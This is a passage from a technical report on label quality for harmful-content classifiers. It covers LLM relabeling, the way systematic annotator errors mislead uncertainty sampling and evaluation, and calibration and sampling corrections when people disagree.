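Some developers run a language model repeatedly to decide which labels to trust. For *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assembled about 1.9 million examples from existing safety datasets and relabeled them with the language model GLM-5.1. If the new label matched the old one, they kept it without further checks. If not, they ran the model three more times. When all three runs agreed, experts reviewed the proposed correction. When the runs split 2–1, the text was labeled "borderline".

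The borderline class lets the classifier learn that some texts have no clear answer, which a majority vote would hide. Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final training set. Liu and colleagues chose this proportion when they balanced the classes, so it isn't an estimate of how common such texts are.

The votes come from one model, so a split shows that the model is unstable on a text, not that people disagree about it. If GLM-5.1 always gives the same answer to a joke that divides people evenly, the joke is never labeled borderline. The model can also give inconsistent answers about a text that people find clear. Three runs are too few to detect instability reliably, because a text that the model labels harmful half the time will still get three matching answers in a quarter of cases.

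How the filter treats a consistent error depends on the old label. If the old label contains the same mistake as the new one, the text enters the training set unchecked. If GLM-5.1 contradicts a correct old label and the experts reject the change, Liu and colleagues remove the text instead of restoring the old label, so the training set loses examples that could have taught the classifier to avoid the error.

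DT-Guard, the resulting classifier, had an average F1 of 0.878 across its tests, slightly above the 0.858 of the best larger competitor. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without the borderline class, so the effect of that class is unknown.

### What consistent errors do to uncertainty sampling

None of these studies trained an active learner on labels with a known LLM bias, but the learner would probably reproduce that bias. Uncertainty sampling efficiently finds the annotator's boundary, even when that boundary is wrong. Suppose the true threshold on the severity scale is 50, but an LLM annotator always places it at 40. Binary search will settle on 40 without encountering any contradictory labels, and the learner will misclassify 10% of texts.

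Suppose an annotator flags half of the non-toxic comments that use "you" several times. If the choice were random, the classifier's predictions would settle near 0.5, and uncertainty sampling would keep selecting these comments. That would waste labels, but the team could see from the batches that something was wrong. If an LLM annotator flags the same half every time, the classifier can learn the pattern. Its predictions then move towards 0 and 1, and uncertainty sampling selects other texts. The team sees uncertainty fall and the classifier agree more and more with the labels, as would also happen if the labels were correct.

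The change could be quick if people labelled the seed set. At first, the classifier would score most of these comments as harmless. The LLM would label them harmful, and training on those labels would push the classifier's predictions towards 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would then select more comments of this kind, and their labels would complete the shift. Selecting by BALD wouldn't prevent this, because the candidate models would all learn the same rule and their predictions would no longer differ.

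The usual controls also do little to catch a labeling model's systematic errors. A second label from the same model will nearly always repeat the first, and other models may share the bias. In OpenAI's cross-check, both halves of the data would contain the error, so neither model would flag it.

Human labels on a small random sample would reveal a bias as large as Haiku's. Among 200 random comments, Haiku would flag about 44, and people would reject about 34 of those flags. A random sample is much less useful for finding a rare error. If the coded slur occurs in one post in a thousand, a sample of 200 posts will probably not contain it.

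Yue and Vance's method for choosing which comments people label has two safeguards against a model that is confident but wrong. They designed it to estimate statistics, such as how toxicity changes with depth, but both safeguards could be used in active learning. The first moves each prediction towards 0.5 when the model has seen too little data to justify its confidence. The second reserves at least a tenth of each main batch for comments drawn at random, so no comment's chance of selection falls to zero. In simulations, leaving out the first safeguard reduced the worst-case coverage of their 95% confidence intervals from 91.6% to 86.2% and barely narrowed the intervals.

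Google's search for close pairs with opposite labels would probably catch the "you" error as well. Two comments that differ only in "you" and "they" are nearly identical, so if the model labels one toxic and the other harmless, the pair is a natural candidate for expert review. The search would be less likely to find a slur that the model doesn't recognise, because the model would label all the similar posts harmless and there would be no opposite label nearby.

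## How can an active learning result be tested when the test labels are disputed?

To test whether active learning helped, researchers usually train one classifier on the texts it selected and another on the same number of randomly chosen texts. They then compare both classifiers' predictions with the labels in a separate test set. People assign those labels too, so the test set can contain the same kinds of mistakes and differences of judgement as the training data.

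### Random errors in the test labels

Random errors narrow the gap between two classifiers on test labels just as they do on training labels. If each test label is wrong with probability e, independently of the classifier's own mistakes, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)a

When 10% of the test labels are wrong (e = 0.10), classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% have measured accuracies of 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four because the label errors multiply every gap by 1 − 2e. The better classifier still scores higher on average, but detecting its lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² = 1.6 times as many test texts, even when both classifiers are tested on the same texts.

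Random label errors distort measured recall (the share of harmful texts that a classifier finds) more when harmful texts are rare. If 5% of test texts are harmful and 2% of labels are wrong at random, 6.8% of the texts are labelled harmful, but only 4.9% are both harmful and labelled harmful. A perfect classifier would flag only that 4.9% among the texts labelled harmful, so its measured recall would be 4.9/6.8, or 72%.

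### Errors that training and test labels share

The formula no longer holds when the same misunderstanding affects both the training labels and the test labels. Suppose 4% of posts contain a coded slur, and crowd-workers label these posts harmless in both sets. One classifier learns from the crowd's labels and another from labels by experts who know the slur.

| | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels |
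|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts without the slur | 95% | 94% |
| Accuracy on posts with the slur | 0% | 100% |
| True accuracy overall | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy against the crowd's test labels | 95.2% | 90.2% |

A team that relied on the crowd's test labels would choose the worse classifier. A project that sends its hardest texts to experts and then tests the resulting classifier on crowd labels could make the same mistake.

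Experiments on images in *TrustNet* (2020) show that measured accuracy can mislead when the training and test labels have the same kind of noise. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy against the noisy test labels fell and then rose again, while accuracy against clean test labels fell almost steadily. Accuracy against the noisy labels recovered because some classes eventually had more wrong labels than right ones, so the classifier and the test labels agreed on the wrong answer.

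In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for naturally occurring label errors in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd-workers checked each flagged example. On average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong.

Correcting the labels in ImageNet, a large image collection, hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Larger models seem to have learned more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if about 9% of the test labels were wrong, instead of 2.9%.

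Part of this reversal follows from how the researchers chose the images. If the original label is wrong, a model that predicts it must get the corrected label wrong. A ResNet-50 also suggested the corrected labels, which people then accepted, and this may favour models of the same family.

Using bad labels to choose between models can lead to a much less accurate choice. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used artificially constructed noisy labels to pick a model from each of 18 collections. In every case, the chosen model was between 1 and 16 percentage points less accurate than the best one in the collection.

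### The limit for a classifier that gives one answer

If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% don't, any single label contradicts at least 40% of them, no matter how well the classifier is trained.

Agreement between annotators is lower than this limit. Two randomly chosen people agree about the comment only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a classifier that gives the majority answer agrees with 60% of people. Annotator agreement is also lower when the disagreement comes from mistakes. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of texts, but a perfect classifier agrees with each of them on 90%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue this more generally in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

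Testing against majority-vote labels hides the limit, because the vote labels the 60–40 comment toxic and gives a classifier full credit for predicting "toxic". *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead scores a classifier against each annotator's stable view, meaning the label that person would choose most often if they judged the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method has four steps.

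1. **Estimate the slip rate.** Let s be the chance that a label differs from the annotator's stable view. Two labels from the same person on the same text then differ with probability r = 2s(1 − s), so s = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. Few people label any one text twice, so the researchers pool texts with similar levels of disagreement to measure r.
2. **Remove the slips.** With two classes, if a share p of the labels are "toxic", the share of people whose stable view is "toxic" is (p − s) / (1 − 2s).
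3. **Draw new test labels.** The method draws at least ten labels for each text from the adjusted shares.
4. **Score the classifier.** Any ordinary measure will do, with every new label counted separately.

The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments that 55 to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier label 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, the method estimates that 54% of labels are stable toxic views, 28% are stable non-toxic views and 18% are slips. Removing the slips changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35.

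The next table shows the effect on an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label and on a real one from a public competition. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, and precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct.

| Measure | Majority predictor, ordinary test | Majority predictor, adjusted | Real classifier, ordinary test | Real classifier, adjusted |
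|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.734 | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.774 | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.494 | 0.827 | 0.499 |

Recall falls this much because about half of the toxic judgements are on comments that most people consider acceptable. For comparison, a majority predictor for everyday images still had an adjusted accuracy of 91.1%.

The majority predictor's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach, but its results on the measures in the table are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. A classifier that flagged more comments would have higher recall, and one that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC. The real classifier's recall is already slightly higher than the majority predictor's.

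The adjustment also removes only some of the slips. In a test on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, it moved the AUC 35.5% of the way towards the value obtained by using each person's most frequent answer as the standard. The method also counts consistent errors as opinions, as when an annotator who doesn't know the coded slur calls it harmless every time. This does little harm if the aim is to predict how people will react, but a classifier that enforces a written policy needs test labels from someone who knows the policy.

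### Scores at different levels of agreement

Test results depend heavily on how many disputed texts the test set contains. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports separate F1 scores for tweets on which five annotators voted 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. It gives these scores for a classifier trained on the study's own 5–0 and 4–1 tweets, and as an average over 81 systems entered in OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive language.

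| Annotators' vote | Study's own classifier | OffensEval systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

When annotators relabeled a sample of the competition's test set, they agreed unanimously on 76% of the tweets and split 3–2 on only 10%. The competition's high scores are therefore due in large part to easy tweets. On such a test set, a large improvement on disputed texts would barely change the overall score.

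The low scores on tweets with a 3–2 vote are partly due to unstable labels. If 55% of people would call a tweet offensive, a vote of five people will label it offensive only 59% of the time, so even a classifier that always predicted the majority view would often be marked wrong. Still, the labels on these tweets contain some information. Training on 900 of them gave an F1 of 0.639, compared with 0.505 for the same tweets with random labels.

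### Calibration when people disagree

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the texts where it gives the class it predicts a probability of 0.8, about 80% should belong to that class. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this measure penalises correct predictions on disputed texts. Suppose people split 60–40 on every text in a group and a classifier predicts exactly that split. The class it rates most likely always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%. The measure counts the difference as an error of 0.4.

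The researchers tested the problem on sentence pairs for natural language inference, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Each pair had 100 labels. A predictor that gave the exact shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of the language model RoBERTa. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses one constant to make all of a model's predictions more or less confident. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and people's answers only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. (With two classes, this distance is simply the difference in probability, so predicting 0.9 when 60% of people agree scores 0.3.)

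A team that relied on expected calibration error could thus trust its model's uncertainty even when it was far from people's. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring that distance directly. They also recommend measuring the gap between the model's entropy and people's, which DAAL uses to select texts, and checking whether the model ranks the classes as people do. These measures need many labels per text. Ordinary calibration is still suitable when a policy gives each text one right answer and the test labels follow it.

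### Why agreement is lower in a selected batch

Active learning also lowers the measured agreement between annotators. In the earlier example, 2% of people take the minority view on easy texts and 30% on borderline ones, so two annotators differ on 4% of the easy texts and 42% of the borderline ones. If 10% of the pool and 80% of the selected batch are borderline, they differ on 7.8% of the pool and 34.4% of the batch, although the annotators and instructions are the same. Kappa may change little, because the batch also has a more even mix of classes. If all the easy texts are harmless and the majority calls half of the borderline texts harmful, kappa falls only from about 0.39 in the pool to 0.29 in the batch.

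Agreement on selected texts is a poor estimate of agreement on a platform's ordinary traffic. This limits what can be concluded from the WildGuardMix prompts that Ferrao and colleagues had students relabel, since the researchers had picked prompts with uncertain predictions. Accuracy on selected texts can be just as unrepresentative. If borderline texts make up 10% of the pool and 80% of the selected batch, a classifier that is right on 98% of easy texts and 70% of borderline ones has an accuracy of 95.2% on the pool, but would score 75.6% on test texts taken from the batch.

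### Correcting for the way texts were selected

If the team knows each text's chance of selection, it can undo this distortion by weighting the text by one over that chance, as Beygelzimer and colleagues did for training. Suppose a pool has 900 easy texts and 100 borderline ones, and the learner draws ten of the easy texts and 40 of the borderline ones at random. Each easy text then stands for 90 texts and each borderline one for 2.5. At the expected rates of disagreement, the weighted estimate is

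(10 × 90 × 4% + 40 × 2.5 × 42%) / 1,000 = 7.8%

The estimate is right on average, but the weights add variance (*On the reusability of samples in active learning*, 2022). In this example, a single disputed text among the ten easy ones adds nine percentage points to the estimate, and the chance that the ten include at least one disputed text is one in three.

Weighting is less clearly useful for training than for testing. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights that remove the bias caused by training on a selected sample, but finds that this bias can help neural networks trained on little data.

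The correction fails for ordinary uncertainty sampling, which always selects the texts with the highest uncertainty scores. Those texts have a selection probability of 1, so each gets a weight of 1, which changes nothing. All other texts have a probability of 0, and no weighting of the selected texts can make up for their absence.

A random slice, like the one in OpenAI's selection, solves this by giving every text a known chance of selection. The slice can also serve as an unbiased sample on its own. With 200 random texts, a team could estimate the 7.8% disagreement rate to within about four percentage points. The team should draw them before the first round, because active learning gradually removes borderline texts from the pool. For rare harms, 200 texts are too few, but the team can give high-scoring texts a greater chance of selection and weight them down to compensate, as long as every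 text has some chance of being selected.

### What simulated experiments leave out

Most evidence on active learning comes from simulations that hide existing labels and reveal them on request. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) argues that these simulations can overstate or understate how well active learning works.

Simulations may underestimate active learning because dataset creators often discard texts that annotators disagreed about. The remaining texts are more alike, so a random sample may do nearly as well as one chosen by active learning. In uncleaned datasets, uncertainty sampling can also keep selecting garbled or mislabelled texts that a real team would discard. But researchers often draw the seed set with a class balance that a real project wouldn't know in advance, and they rarely let the kind of text change over time. Both choices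 make active learning look better.

Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations underestimate active learning more often than they overestimate it. For harmful text, the opposite seems at least as likely. In Baumler and colleagues' tests on "respect", entropy sampling did worse than random sampling on the full pool but did better on texts with unanimous labels. A dataset without disputed texts leaves out the cases that entropy sampling handles worst.

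Simulations also usually assume that every text takes the same time to label. Suppose an easy text takes 10 seconds and a borderline one takes 30. A random batch with 10% borderline texts then averages 12 seconds per label, while a batch chosen by active learning with 80% borderline texts averages 26. If active learning needs half as many labels, it still takes slightly more of the annotators' time than random sampling.

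The stored labels come from a fixed set of people, so a simulation can't show what would happen if the team retrained its annotators, clarified the policy or hired an expert. It also leaves out any extra errors annotators would make when given a larger share of borderline texts. The original annotators probably saw borderline texts mixed in with many easy ones. People who see four borderline texts out of five, some of them distressing, may tire sooner or gradually change their standards.

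### What a sound report includes

A result from one run is weak evidence, because the seed set and the random starting point of training both affect which texts the learner selects. Uy used 100 matched runs for each comparison, which is practical with logistic regression but less so with language models. Margatina and Aletras calculate that even a modest study, with five selection methods, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets, requires training 1,250 models. Researchers therefore often skip tuning, although different settings might change which method performs best. Some training runs also fail outright, and uncertainty sampling with a failed model amounts to random sampling, so researchers should report how many runs failed and how they handled them.

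An evaluation should report performance after every round, since a method can lead at 35 labels and have almost no advantage at 400. It should also include measures for both hard and soft labels. Macro-F1 treats predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same class as identical, while Jensen-Shannon divergence shows which is closer to the distribution of annotators' labels. Van der Meer and colleagues reported both measures, along with scores for the annotators for whom the model performed worst.

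For a filter, the most relevant figure is the share of harmful texts it detects at the false alarm rate the platform will accept. In Uy's telescope data, this detection rate got worse while balanced accuracy improved. The detection rate is also very sensitive to wrong test labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 texts, 500 of them harmful, and annotators missed 100 of the 500. They labelled 9,600 texts harmless, so a limit of 0.5% allows 48 false alarms. A perfect classifier gives the 500 harmful texts its highest scores, but each of the 100 that annotators missed counts as a false alarm. The classifier reaches the limit after flagging about half of the harmful texts, so its measured detection rate is about 48%.

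Experts can find most of these errors by rechecking the "harmless" test texts with the highest harm scores. They should recheck the top-scoring texts from every classifier in the comparison, because correcting only the errors found with one classifier would favour it, as label suggestions from ResNet-50 may have done on ImageNet.
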